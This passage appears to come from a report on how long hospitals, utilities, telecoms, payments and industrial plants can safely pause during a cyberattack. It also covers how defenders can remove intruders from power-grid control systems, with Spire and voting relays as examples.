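In 2025 King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death, says Britain's NHS* reports that the trust's investigation listed a long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors. The Independent's summary, that the patient died as a result of the wait, is stronger than the trust's statement. Unlike claims data, an investigation of one case can trace how a delay contributed to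 a death. It cannot establish how many other patients the attack harmed, or prove that this patient would have lived with a prompt result.

### Working on paper

Hospitals prepare for computer failures with downtime procedures. Staff write notes, prescriptions and sample labels by hand, and telephone urgent results or carry them to the ward. A well-prepared hospital also keeps recent copies of its patient, medicine and allergy lists on paper or on a computer outside the main network. These procedures give the hospital as a whole what would be called a fail-degraded mode in a machine.

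The attacked San Diego hospitals used paper records, and the disruption lasted four weeks. Clinicians told Dameff and colleagues that the first two weeks were the worst, before people found workarounds. These accounts are anecdotal, but they fit the recovery in patient numbers that McGlave and colleagues measured.

The copied information probably becomes unreliable first. On a ward of 30 patients where doctors change two prescriptions per patient each day, 30 changes will exist only in handwriting after 12 hours. Without a recent copy, staff must first work out who their patients are, as they did at Hillel Yaffe. Losing the pharmacy system can also lead to medication errors, according to *Empowering the nursing workforce for cyber-resilience*.

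Some services cannot run well on paper. Among outpatient services, imaging lost the most Medicare revenue in the first week of an attack, an average of 44 per cent. A scanner may still work, but doctors have trouble viewing or sharing its images. Attacks also strain staff. During an attack in 2022, emergency nurses at a hospital in Washington State reportedly called 911 for help because they had more patients than they could care for.

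Meanwhile, postponed work accumulates. If a hospital that normally performs 50 planned operations a day manages only 40 for 30 days, it postpones 300. If it can do five extra operations a day once the computers return, it needs 60 days to catch up. A pause can therefore keep harming patients long after the systems are running again, especially those whose cancer is growing while they wait.

### What a hospital can pause

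The times below are rough estimates for a prepared hospital. The studies of cyberattacks support the general pattern more than the individual figures.

| What stops | How long most patients can manage | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and routine scheduling | weeks | staff have a copy of the appointments |
| Planned operations | days to weeks | urgent and cancer cases continue, there or elsewhere |
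| Electronic records | days, or weeks with rising risk | recent copies and practised paper procedures |
| Laboratory computers | hours for routine tests | urgent tests continue by hand or at another laboratory |
| Sharing of images | minutes to hours in an emergency | doctors can view images at the scanner, or ambulances go elsewhere |
| Network links to bedside devices | days | the devices work alone, and staff watch them and their alarms |
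| A ventilator for a paralysed patient | minutes at most | a spare or a person with a bag takes over |

A hospital that disconnects its computers deliberately can print its lists, call in extra staff and divert ambulances beforehand, so fewer of its patients may die than in the attacked hospitals in the Medicare data. However, many of those attacks disrupted care only slightly or not at all, and a complete shutdown could be worse than the average attack. The estimates for severe attacks are probably a better guide to the risk of a complete shutdown.

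Neighbouring hospitals should not disconnect at the same time if they can avoid it. Taking turns keeps emergency departments, scanners and laboratories available nearby, but it gives an intruder more time in the hospitals still waiting to disconnect. A regional authority would have to weigh that risk against the number of patients the remaining hospitals can treat, and it can only do so quickly if it knows their spare capacity in advance.

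## How long other infrastructures can stand still

Most machines are much easier to stop than a ventilator. When an office lift loses power, springs close its brake, which electricity had been holding open, and the car stays where it is until a technician comes. A packing line in a biscuit factory is easier still. The conveyor stops, biscuits pile up and the manager sends the shift home. Both machines pass the three tests, because they come to rest without help, stay at rest and endanger almost nobody. (A passenger who needs insulin could not wait in the lift overnight, so even here the grace time has a limit.)

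Water, gas, telephone and payment networks can stop safely for longer than a ventilator but not for as long as a lift. How long depends mostly on their reserves, and even a short stop can be dangerous if restarting takes days.

### Water

Many waterworks pump treated water into tanks on high ground, from which it flows to the taps by gravity. The pumps and their controllers can then stop for a while without customers noticing. Suppose a town of 50,000 people uses 150 litres per person a day, or 7,500 cubic metres in total, and has a good reserve of 5,000 cubic metres in its tank. That supply lasts 16 hours, or 32 if people halve their use. A hilltop district that relies on a booster pump and has no tank loses its water within minutes of the pump stopping.

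A waterworks that pauses should restart before its tank is empty, because restarting after that takes days instead of minutes. Once the tank is empty, the pipes lose pressure and dirty groundwater can leak in through cracks. The waterworks then has to refill the pipes, drive out the air, flush them and test for bacteria, and the laboratory cultures take about a day.

When the water supply fails, healthy people can manage for days on bottled water and tankers. Dialysis clinics, which clean the blood of patients with kidney failure, have less time because each treatment uses more than 100 litres of water and most patients need three a week. Firefighters may have no time at all, because a large fire could start while the hydrants are dry.

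At many works, staff can start pumps and turn valves by hand. Disinfection is harder to do by hand because it depends on frequent measurements. If nobody can treat the water properly, the works has to stop supplying it and rely on the water already in the tank.

### Gas

Gas networks also take much longer to restart once they have lost pressure. Some boilers and cookers have a pilot light, a small flame that ignites the main burner. It goes out when the pressure drops, and if the gas returns, it flows unburnt into the building and can catch fire. Technicians therefore have to shut off the gas to every customer, restore the pressure and relight the appliances building by building.

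On 21 January 2019, the temperature in Newport, Rhode Island, fell to about −17 °C, and the local gas company, National Grid, lost pressure during the morning. It shut down the town's low-pressure network at 6:50 p.m., according to the Rhode Island Division of Public Utilities and Carriers' *Summary Investigation Into the Aquidneck Island Gas Service Interruption* (2019). Pressure in the pipeline supplying the island had by then been recovering for almost three hours, but this no longer helped, because customers all over the network had already lost their gas and the company did not know which of them had pilot lights. The outage lasted seven days and affected 7,455 customers.

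National Grid (2019) reported that a thousand of its own employees worked on the response. They restored an average of about 1,065 customers a day, or roughly one per employee, though many of them will have had jobs other than relighting boilers. A smaller British case was similar. According to Utility Week, engineers visited each of 3,500 properties to turn off the gas at the meter, and more than 100 engineers came from other parts of the country to help.

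A house without heating cools slowly. If it is −15 °C outside and the house starts at 20 °C, its temperature after t hours is −15 + 35 × e^(−t/40). The 40 hours is an invented but plausible measure of how well the house holds its heat. The temperature falls to 10 °C after about 13 hours and to freezing after 34. For a frail person with no electric heater and nowhere else to go, the grace time is at most a day, while the restart takes a week. In cold weather, even a brief interruption is unsafe if it lets the pressure collapse. The UK government's *National Emergency Plan* treats disconnecting homes as a last resort.

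PHMSA, the American pipeline safety agency, lists no deaths or injuries in *Events Contributing to Natural Gas Outages on National Grid's Distribution System* (2019) and gives a slightly lower count of 7,100 customers. Newport was a small part of its region, the rest of which still had gas, and the governor sent the National Guard to help. If a large city lost its gas, there would be fewer warm places nearby for each cold household.

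The computers that regulate the pressure are easier to do without. In Newport, technicians opened bypass valves by hand to let more gas into the network, and a technician in Massachusetts took manual control of a malfunctioning pipeline valve. However, they needed time to get there. The company also could not keep part of the town supplied by closing off the rest. Newport had 449 emergency shut-off valves, but there was no plan for using them to divide the network, and the technicians on the island had no maps showing where the valves were.

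### Emergency calls

On 18 September 2025 the Australian telephone company Optus had its contractor, Nokia, upgrade a firewall, which filters network traffic. RNZ reports that Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions, and that Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting the calls. Ordinary calls found another path, but calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, failed. According to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, an independent review by Kerry Schott found that about 75 per cent of more than 600 emergency calls failed over 14 hours, or roughly one every two minutes.

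Early accounts linked four deaths to the outage. Michael West Media's *'Mistakes, gaps' during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) puts the number related to unconnected calls at two. A count of failed calls cannot show whether an ambulance would have saved those who died.

Australian phones are supposed to switch to another company's network when their own cannot carry an emergency call. Schott's review did not resolve why so many failed to switch, according to TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society. One plausible reason is that a phone readily looks for another network when its own disappears, but may keep trying its own if that network is still visible but cannot complete the call.

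Isolating equipment and changing firewalls are also among the first things defenders do to contain an intruder. The Optus upgrade was routine work scheduled for after midnight, and it still cut off emergency calls. Anyone who does similar work in a hurry should place test calls to the emergency service immediately afterwards, from every region the equipment serves.

First counts of failed calls tend to be too low. After an earlier Optus outage, in November 2023, the number rose from 228 to around 2,700 (Davis, 2024, *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*). When the network of Telstra, the country's largest telephone company, failed on 8 July 2026, the company first identified 333 unsuccessful emergency calls. By the next day it had made 639 welfare checks, according to IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Update*. Seven people said they needed help. Part of the rise came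 from a second fault, which engineers discovered only after repairing the first. They fixed it at 1:30 p.m. on 9 July. The outage had begun at 2:50 a.m. the day before, so emergency calls were unreliable for almost 35 hours.

Telstra's welfare checks identified no adverse outcomes, according to SBS News' *Revealed* (2026). Two deaths in one outage and none in another are too few to estimate how many people would die in an hour without emergency calls. The grace time for somebody whose heart has stopped is a few minutes, and a Telstra customer's phone could need 90 seconds, a large part of that time, to find another network. The grace time for a whole region lasts only until somebody next needs to make such a call.

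### Payments

The Telstra failure also disrupted payment terminals at up to 80,000 businesses. The Nationals, an opposition party, cited this figure from Telstra's evidence to a Senate inquiry in their press release *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*. Customers with cash could still pay, and some terminals can store card payments and send them later. A day without cards is unlikely to injure many people. After several days, households without cash may struggle to buy food, medicine or fuel, though shops could give credit to customers they know.

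Settlement is the step in which banks pay one another what they owe as a result of their customers' payments. Many central banks close their settlement systems overnight or at weekends, so a pause of two days is routine if everyone expects it. An unexpected pause is riskier because the debts keep growing. If one bank's debt to another grows by 5 million a day, it reaches 15 million after three days, and the second bank may stop accepting the first bank's payments. People can settle a few large debts by hand, but not millions of small ones.

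When electronic payments stop, the direct harm is financial. Any estimate of how long a modern economy could go without them before people got hurt is largely guesswork, because no country has tried it for long.

### Molten metal and chemical reactions

An aluminium smelter passes a large electric current through aluminium oxide dissolved in a bath of molten salts. The current separates out the metal and keeps the bath liquid. Suppose a cell holds 8 tonnes of bath and loses heat at 0.6 MW. Freezing the bath releases about 500 kilojoules per kilogram, or 4 gigajoules in total, which covers the loss for just under two hours. A real cell may last some hours longer, because the bath starts a little above its freezing point, the pool of metal below it also holds heat, and the losses shrink as the cell cools. Once the bath has frozen, workers may have to break out the solid contents and rebuild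 the cell.

Glass furnaces have the same problem. In both cases the owner can lose a valuable plant without anyone getting hurt, so o(f) = 0 and the grace time in the strict sense has no fixed limit. The owner will still resist an order to halt for longer than the metal stays liquid.

Some chemical reactions are dangerous in the opposite way, because they give off heat and speed up as they get hotter. If the cooling stops while the ingredients are still reacting, the temperature may rise by 1 °C in the first minute. If the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, the first ten degrees take about seven minutes, the next ten less than four and the next ten less than two. In theory the temperature would rise without limit within 10/ln 2, or about 14, minutes. In practice the ingredients run out or the vessel vents or bursts first.

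Chemical engineers can often design plants to avoid this danger. If a plant adds one ingredient slowly, so that it reacts as soon as it enters, closing the feed valve ends the heating within minutes. Other plants keep a substance on hand to stop the reaction. The cooling still has to work until the reaction has died down, but for a much shorter time than in a nuclear reactor.

### Data centres

Data centres typically have batteries for some minutes and diesel generators for a day or more. They also need cooling. Without it, the air in a 2,000 cubic metre hall with 1 MW of servers would warm by 25 °C in a minute if it absorbed all the heat. Walls and metal cabinets absorb much of the heat, which delays the rise by some minutes. The servers then switch themselves off, and the stopped hall is not a danger to anyone.

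The danger lies in what the servers were doing. If a data centre hosts several functions with grace times G₁, G₂ and so on, counted after each one's own fallback, its grace time is the shortest of them:

G = min(G₁, G₂, …).

A data hall that runs a payroll system can stop for a week, but if it also runs ambulance dispatch, it can stop only for as long as dispatchers can cope on paper. The operator may not know whether a hall runs anything so urgent, because customers of a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing capacity) seldom have to say what depends on their programs. The restart can also take longer than the repair, because some programs cannot start until others, such as the one that checks passwords, are running.

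In the table, "est." marks estimates from general engineering practice or from the invented examples above.

| Function | When it stops | Grace time | What sets it | Can people take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office lift | car stays in place | hours (est.) | health of trapped passengers | yes, technicians free them by hand |
| Packing line | goods pile up | no fixed limit (est.) | nothing, unless the goods are essential | yes, slowly |
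| Piped water | tanks drain, then pressure falls | hours to a day or two (est.) | storage, fires, dialysis | pumps yes, disinfection partly |
| Gas in cold weather | pilot lights go out, homes cool | hours until pressure fails (Newport), then up to a day (est.) | pressure, weather, relighting | valves yes, lost pressure no |
| Emergency calls | callers get no help | minutes for the worst cases (est.) | next life-threatening emergency | partly, through other networks |
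| Card payments | customers need cash | days (est.) | cash and credit | yes, at first |
| Settlement | debts between banks grow | a weekend if planned, perhaps a day if not (est.) | trust between banks | only for a few large payments |
| Aluminium smelting | bath solidifies | no fixed limit for people, hours for the plant (est.) | heat in the cell | no, the cell needs current |
| Heat-producing reaction | temperature runs away | minutes (est.) | reaction rate, unreacted ingredients | rarely in time |
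| Data centre | hosted services stop | that of the most urgent service | its customers | depends on the service |

### How dependence shortens grace times

These grace times can mislead because they are based on everything else still working. The Telstra failure disrupted several services that had no fault of their own. A missing software update on a GPS card produced incorrect date information, which upset the timing of the mobile network. The Australian Rail Track Corporation uses that network to talk to train drivers, so it paused its services. Information Age's *Telstra suffers major mobile outage* reports that some passengers sat in stationary trains for up to two hours, hundreds of traffic signals in South Australia went offline, and people could not receive the codes they needed to log in to government services.

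Backup power hides such links until it runs out. A service stops when its own store is empty, and the store starts to empty when the first of its inputs fails. If s is the number of hours the store lasts, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times at which the inputs fail after using up their backups, the service stops at

T = s + min(t₁, t₂, …).

If the town with the 16-hour tank loses electricity at midnight, its pumping station has enough diesel for 24 hours, so the town should have water for 40. But the station is unstaffed, is controlled over the mobile network and stops pumping if the link fails. The batteries at the phone masts last four hours, so the pumps stop at 4 a.m. with 20 hours of diesel left. The town runs out of water at 8 p.m., 20 hours after the power failed.

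Spain had its electricity back within 16 hours in April 2025, so a blackout of that length would leave this town four hours to spare instead of 24. An operator who drives to the station with a key and runs the pumps by hand can win back most of the difference. If the blackout lasts longer, the town also needs more diesel, and someone has to order it before the phones stop. (All the figures except the Spanish one are invented. Real masts and waterworks vary a great deal.)

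The Newport outage was a real example of such a chain. At 4:45 a.m. a backup power supply failed at a plant in Providence that stored liquefied natural gas and turned it back into gas for the coldest hours. The plant shut down automatically and its valves froze, so it could not restart. Providence drew more gas from the pipeline that also served Newport, at the pipeline's far end. At 7:20 a.m. the pipeline's operator tried to send more gas, but a valve with a programming error cut the flow instead. The pressure at the island's only supply point fell from 477 pounds per square inch before the plant shut down to 36 shortly after noon. The first customers called about their gas at 11:09 a.m.

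The first calls came 6 hours and 24 minutes after the power failure. A gas network gives this much warning because gas moves slowly, at 10 to 30 miles an hour according to the Rhode Island Division of Public Utilities and Carriers. Much of that time went unused. The plant's staff did not tell the pipeline's operator about the shutdown, and PHMSA found that the operator learned only five hours later that the plant was in trouble. National Grid started organising portable LNG equipment at 11:30 a.m. The first unit arrived at 8:30 p.m., two minutes after technicians closed the last valve on the low-pressure network.

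Both investigations concluded that the outage required the very high demand, the plant's failure and the faulty valve to coincide. That conclusion rests on computer modelling by Enbridge, the pipeline's owner, which had programmed the valve and had an interest in the result. The state regulator did not check the model independently, though it saw no reason to doubt it.

National Grid had closed a small LNG plant in Newport in 2010 because it believed the plant was no longer needed. Gas from there would probably have prevented the outage. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another and leave little slack in time or capacity. Storage provides such slack, but it looks like waste in years without an emergency. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects accidents to be inevitable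 in systems where companies introduce AI agents, too.

Two infrastructures can also depend on each other. The LNG plant needed electricity to deliver gas, and many power stations need gas to generate electricity. Britain's planners are therefore working out the order in which gas-fired power stations should be told to stop during a gas shortage without disrupting the electricity grid, according to UKOPA (2025), an association of pipeline operators. A defender who halts one of two such infrastructures has to count the other's backup as part of the grace time.

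### What can stop, and for how long

Lifts and packing lines can stop safely at any time. So can a smelter, if injuries are the only harm counted, and a data centre, if its customers have nothing urgent running there.

Operators can use the tank level to calculate how long water pumps can stop. Settlement can stop for a weekend with notice, and card payments can probably stop for a day or more. For these functions, the defender needs a deadline for restarting and a rehearsed restart procedure.

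Gas pressure in cold weather, emergency call services and the cooling of a reaction under way must be maintained without interruption, as must flight controls, reactor cooling, grid frequency and the ventilation of a paralysed patient.

Several placements are uncertain. In summer a gas outage mainly leaves people without hot water or gas for cooking, so a town might get through a week of relighting without serious harm. A single telephone network could move to the functions that can stop for a while if phones reliably switched to its competitors, but the Australian outages give little reason to count on that yet. The evidence used to place payments comes from outages of about a day, and nobody knows when a longer one would become dangerous. Data centres are the hardest to place because it depends on which of their customers are urgent, and often no list of those customers exists.

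## Removing an intruder while the function continues

Some functions, such as maintaining grid frequency, gas pressure in winter or a paralysed patient's breathing, cannot stop while investigators search a computer, so defenders have to remove the intruder while the function continues. Engineers already know how to keep these functions going when a part breaks, but spare parts often protect much less against an intruder than against a fault.

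### Faults and intruders

A protective relay is a small computer that measures current and voltage in a substation. When it detects a short circuit or an overload, it trips a circuit breaker, meaning it opens the breaker to cut the power. According to *Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations*, by Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues, operators may install several relays for the same job and let any one of them trip the breaker on its own.

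Letting either of two relays cut the power works well against faults, because relays that fail independently rarely fail together. It also causes more unnecessary power cuts, since either relay can cause one. Operators have reason to accept these cuts, because a large transformer costs millions of dollars and takes over a year to procure.

An intruder in one of these relays can disconnect customers at will, and every extra relay is another place to break in. If both relays are the same model, a flaw that lets an intruder into one probably gives access to the other. An intruder who disables both is a common cause of failure and leaves the transformer unprotected.

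An intruder can also choose when to attack, for instance while technicians have the backup out of service. Even the safety equipment may be a target. *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, lists Triton, a malicious program that in 2017 targeted systems protecting human life at a Saudi petrochemical plant. A system that is fail-operational for any single fault may therefore still fail unsafely once an intruder is inside.

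### Cutting the connections

The least disruptive form of containment keeps the equipment running but cuts its outside connections. Engineers call this island operation if the plant or network keeps delivering its function while disconnected. This is easier if the plant's operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, can work without the company's office computers.

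Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest refined-fuel pipeline in the United States, shut down 8,850 km of pipeline in 2021 after intruders broke into its office systems. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the shutdown as a precaution that caused fuel shortages along the East Coast for a week. The pipeline could stop safely, but its customers depended on the fuel.

Industrial security standards account for the harm that a defence can itself cause. iTeh Standards' summary of *IEC 62443-3-3*, an international standard for industrial control systems, includes "support of essential functions" among the constraints on a secure design. An office computer can sensibly lock out anyone who types five wrong passwords, but the same rule could keep a control-room operator from the controls during an emergency. The American standards institute NIST takes a similar view in its *Guide to Operational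 Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which it summarises as guidance on securing these systems while addressing their particular performance, reliability and safety needs.

In *CI Fortify*, the Australian Signals Directorate says operators should be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. They should also be able to rebuild those systems completely.

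The American agency CISA adopted the idea in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, it told operators to plan for isolated operation "for weeks to months" and to assume that intruders will already have some access to the OT network in a conflict. The American Hospital Association (2026) welcomed the guidance as useful for hospitals too.

In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its foreign partners published a more detailed guide. An operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, and the customers who need it most, such as other essential services. It then sets a target for them, such as a number of litres a day or megawatts. This amounts to planning a fail-degraded mode. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, pointed out that electricity and transport companies can choose which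 customers to serve when capacity is short, but water systems are not designed for that.

Next, the operator records every connection to the vital systems, including those that suppliers use for maintenance, and decides where to cut each one. The guide's example, for a fictitious electricity transmission company, cuts them in five steps:

1. Staff working from home lose remote access to the OT network.
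2. Staff on the company's premises lose remote access too.
3. The company disconnects its OT network from all its other networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to the OT networks of other operators.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

The company should decide beforehand what would trigger each step. The early steps mostly inconvenience its own staff, so it can take them on weak evidence. The last step may also leave it without automatic data from the companies it has to coordinate with.

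Isolation often fails because of a connection nobody recognized. The Directorate's examples include shared data storage, the service that checks passwords, and the source of accurate time. Substation devices need clocks that agree closely. An ordinary clock that drifts by one second a day would be a millisecond off in less than 90 seconds, which is too much for some protection schemes. A substation therefore needs its own source of time before anyone cuts the network that supplies the time.

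The Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may not reveal every dependency. For example, if two systems can each fall back on the other, testing them one at a time will not show that both depend on outside connections. Testing all of them carries some risk, but the operator can choose a day with mild weather and plenty of staff, and reconnect if something goes wrong.

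*Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises companies with many sites to exempt data flows from disconnection if losing them could make operation unsafe or cause harm on a national scale. One way to protect such a flow is a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. A plant can then send measurements to a distant control room, but nothing can come back through the same link. This protects monitoring but does not help a plant that needs instructions from outside. The Australian guide also warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operation, for instance by blocking the replies that some programs wait for.

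Companies with widely scattered sites may depend on a telephone company's lines and be unable to isolate each site physically. The Directorate advises them to encrypt the traffic with separate devices and to treat the lines as potentially hostile. Encryption stops an intruder on the line from reading or altering commands, but it does not prevent outages.

Operating in isolation also becomes riskier over time. The isolated computers miss security updates, outside experts can no longer monitor them, and staff carry data in and out on memory sticks that may be infected. If many operators isolate themselves at once, they compete for the same technicians, fuel and chemicals. The Directorate concedes that operators may at first struggle to achieve complete isolation, so three months is better understood as a goal for investment than as a period most of them could manage today.

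Isolation keeps an intruder from receiving new orders or spreading further, but it does not remove a malicious program already on the controller, and that program may still act after the controller is isolated. The Directorate therefore pairs isolation with rebuilding from tested copies of software and settings that the operator keeps offline. NIST's draft *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for factories, reasoning that manufacturers need a plan to restore operations because defences cannot eliminate every risk.

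### Running the equipment by hand

If nobody trusts the controller, people may be able to do its work for a while. In December 2015, intruders took control of computers at several Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers remotely, cutting power to large numbers of customers. The companies sent staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within hours. The attack had also damaged equipment that connected the control rooms to the substations, so the companies went without some remote control for a considerable time afterwards.

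Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, faced a similar choice in March 2019, when ransomware spread through its computers. The company isolated its plants and switched many of them to manual operation. Its smelters, whose molten metal would have frozen during a long halt, largely kept running. The plants that press aluminium into shapes to order lost much of their output at first, because their staff needed the computers to know what to make.

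Both companies could rely on people who still knew how to run the equipment without its usual computers. That knowledge fades if nobody uses it, so CISA's advice includes practising the switch to manual operation.

Manual work also takes far more people. A distributor might have 40 unstaffed substations that a few dispatchers normally control from one room. Keeping one person at each substation around the clock means covering 168 hours a week. With a 35-hour week, that takes 4.8 people per substation, or 192 in all. Most companies don't have that many trained staff to spare, so they would have to staff only the most important substations and send crews to the others when something needs switching.

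People can also take over only tasks that are slow enough for them to perform. They can open a breaker to reroute power, but they cannot do the job of a protective relay. The industry standard that Bommareddy and colleagues cite requires a relay to react within a quarter of a power cycle, about 4.2 milliseconds on a 60 Hz grid. In Spain in April 2025, even 20 seconds was too short for control-room staff. A manual fallback therefore needs trustworthy automatic protection.

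### Controllers that tolerate a traitor

Another approach is to build the controller so that an intruder who takes over part of it cannot misuse it. Spire, an experimental control system for power grids, does this for the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) master, the central server in a control room that collects measurements from the field and sends out commands. Spire replaces this server with several replicas that have to agree on every measurement and command, and on their order.

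A Byzantine replica is one that may send false messages, send none, or send different messages to different recipients. *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research showing that a system needs 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f Byzantine ones.

Let n be the number of replicas. The intruder's f replicas may refuse to answer, so the system must be able to decide after hearing from only n − f. But the silent ones may be honest replicas with slow connections, and then f of those that did answer may be lying. The intruder could try to persuade one group of n − f replicas to open a breaker and another group to keep it closed. Two such groups have at least

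2(n − f) − n = n − 2f

members in common. An honest replica never supports two conflicting decisions. The intruder therefore fails if at least one shared member is honest, which is certain when n − 2f is greater than f. That requires at least 3f + 1 replicas.

With three replicas and one intruder, two groups of two may have only the intruder in common. With four replicas, any two groups of three share at least two members, and one of those must be honest. (Three altimeters were enough in an aeroplane because a computer could compare all three readings directly.)

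Identical replicas alone would still not help much, since an intruder who breaks into one can use the same method on the rest. Babay and colleagues therefore give each replica a different version of the program. A special compiler produces these versions from the source code, randomly rearranging each one without changing what it does. An attack that relies on one version's arrangement is then extremely unlikely to work on another.

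A patient intruder could still get into the replicas one after another. To prevent this, Spire regularly takes each replica out of service, wipes it and restarts it with a clean new version. If k replicas may be away at the same time, the others have to decide after hearing from n − f − k. Every absent replica makes both groups one member smaller, so it shrinks their overlap by two. The requirement becomes

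n − 2f − 2k > f, or n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

For one intruder and one replica under repair (f = k = 1), this gives six:

| Replicas | Number that must agree | Smallest overlap of two groups | Safe from one intruder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | no |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | no, the shared member may be the intruder |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | yes |

If the system wipes one replica every four hours (an illustrative schedule), it renews all six in a day. An intruder in one replica has at most about a day to break into a second before losing the first. The defenders don't need to know which replica the intruder is in, or even that an intruder exists. Few other defences remove an unnoticed intruder, and this one does so without interrupting control.

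Spire can also recover from some failures that exceed its limits. If too many replicas crash and lose their data, the system can reset itself and read the current state of the grid from the field devices. It cannot recover the stored history of measurements this way.

### How Spire fared in tests

A red team (attackers working for the defenders) from Sandia National Laboratories tested Spire at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory from 27 March to 7 April 2017, according to *Spire*, the project page of its developers at the Johns Hopkins DSN Lab. The team first attacked a commercial control system that the organisers had set up following NIST's recommended practices. Starting from the office network, the team gained control of a field device within hours.

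From the same starting point, the team could not see into Spire. The organisers then connected the team directly to Spire's network, but two days of attacks did not disrupt the system. On the third day, they gave the team one replica and Spire's source code, but the team still could not disturb the control of the simulated grid.

This is encouraging, but the comparison with the commercial system makes replication look better than the test justifies. SERDP-ESTCP, the American defence research programme behind the project, describes the commercial system as compliant with NIST but "otherwise undefended". Babay and colleagues credit most of Spire's early success to careful network setup, which an ordinary control system could copy. Replication mattered mainly on the third day. Spire also ran with only four replicas, so it did not wipe and restart them automatically. The developers acknowledge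 that the red team might have caused damage with more time.

In early 2018, Spire ran with six replicas at a Hawaiian Electric power station that was no longer generating power but still had working control systems connected to the grid. For six days it controlled three real circuit breakers, along with simulated equipment, without disturbing the plant's other systems. It also updated the operators' screens faster than the plant's commercial system. The trial showed that the full design could run in a real plant, but nobody was attacking it, and three breakers are a very small part of a grid.

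Replicating the central server still leaves the system open to several kinds of attack. The field devices that carry out the server's commands are still single computers. Spire puts a protective computer in front of each device and connects the two by a direct cable, which makes the device harder to reach but does not help once an intruder is inside the device. A flaw in the operating system that all the replicas share could let an intruder take over every replica at once, so the developers used a recent version with few extra programs. The compiler's rearrangement of the program would not remove a mistake in its logic. An intruder who steals an operator's login could also give commands that all six replicas would carry out.

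### Relays that vote

Bommareddy and colleagues extended voting to field devices with a version for protective relays. A breaker acts only if f + 1 relays request the same action at about the same time, where f is the number of compromised relays the system must tolerate. If f is one, two relays must agree to trip the breaker, so an intruder who controls only one can't cut off customers. Two uncompromised relays must also be available to trip it when the grid needs protection. Allowing for one compromised relay and one under repair, the system needs four relays. The general formula is 2f + k + 1, where k is the number of relays under repair at once.

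Relays need fewer copies than control servers because a breaker's state depends only on the latest command, so the relays do not have to agree on the order of a long series of commands. Each request also carries a signature and the time, so that nobody can record it and reuse it later. Needing two fewer relays matters because each one costs tens of thousands of dollars and a grid contains many of them.

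The design met the 4.2-millisecond limit in laboratory tests. Sandia tested it in a 2022 red-team experiment with relays from Siemens, GE and Hitachi Energy, according to the Johns Hopkins DSN Lab's *Real-Time Byzantine Resilient Systems*. *ByzSec* (Bonebrake, Sebastian Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) reports that a related design met the performance requirements of a protection scheme for 345,000-volt equipment. This is fairly good evidence that voting relays can be fast enough.

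Bommareddy and colleagues assume that the intruder cannot touch the equipment or falsify the measurements that all the relays receive. In their design, the breaker and the computer attached to it remain a single point of failure.

### A defence that stopped what it protected

On 19 July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an intruder, disabled Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's program watches for signs of intruders and runs deep inside the operating system, so the defect crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, before they could receive a correction over the network. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals in several countries lost access to records and postponed treatment.

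CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but repairs took much longer because technicians had to fix many computers one at a time. A hospital with 3,000 affected machines, 25 technicians and a repair time of 15 minutes per machine would need 30 hours of uninterrupted work to restart them all, 120 times as long as for one machine.

A security program installed on every computer could make them all fail, even if the computers are otherwise different. If all six of Spire's replicas ran the same monitoring program and received the same bad update at once, their varied software would not protect them. Babay and colleagues avoided this problem with their own intrusion detector, which received copies of the network traffic and could not interfere with control. The power plant's engineers accepted the detector only on that condition.

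Operators can also install updates in stages. If they update one of six replicas each day and watch it before continuing, a bad update disables only one replica, and the other five can keep the system running. But a good update takes six days to reach every replica, and an intruder could use the old flaw in the meantime. For an urgent flaw, operators might reasonably shorten the wait to an hour, but updating all six at once would lose the protection that separate replicas provide.

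### One compromised substation

An invented example makes the choices easier to compare. A grid company finds an intruder in a substation's station controller, the computer that collects measurements and passes the control room's commands to the breakers. The substation supplies 30,000 people and a hospital. Its protective relays work without the controller, and staff can operate the breakers from a panel on site. The nearest crew is 40 minutes away.

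| Response | Time needed | What happens to the supply | What the intruder can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the whole substation | minutes | stops, and the hospital runs on generators | nothing there while the power is off |
| Switch off only the controller | minutes | continues, but the control room can neither see nor switch the substation | use any other device already compromised |
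| Cut the controller's outside links | minutes | continues, also without remote control | operate the breakers through programs already on the controller |
| Hand over to staff on site | 40 minutes | continues, with slower switching | little, if the panel bypasses the controller |
| Replace the controller | hours | continues under the crew's control | return, if the new controller has the same flaw |

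Switching off the whole substation is the surest way to end the intruder's control of the breakers, but it causes the power cut the company wants to avoid. Switching off only the controller is often better, if the breakers hold their positions when it stops. Engineers must know this beforehand from the design or a test, because some equipment opens the breakers when the signal is lost. The grace time then lasts until remote switching is next needed, which may be minutes or days away.

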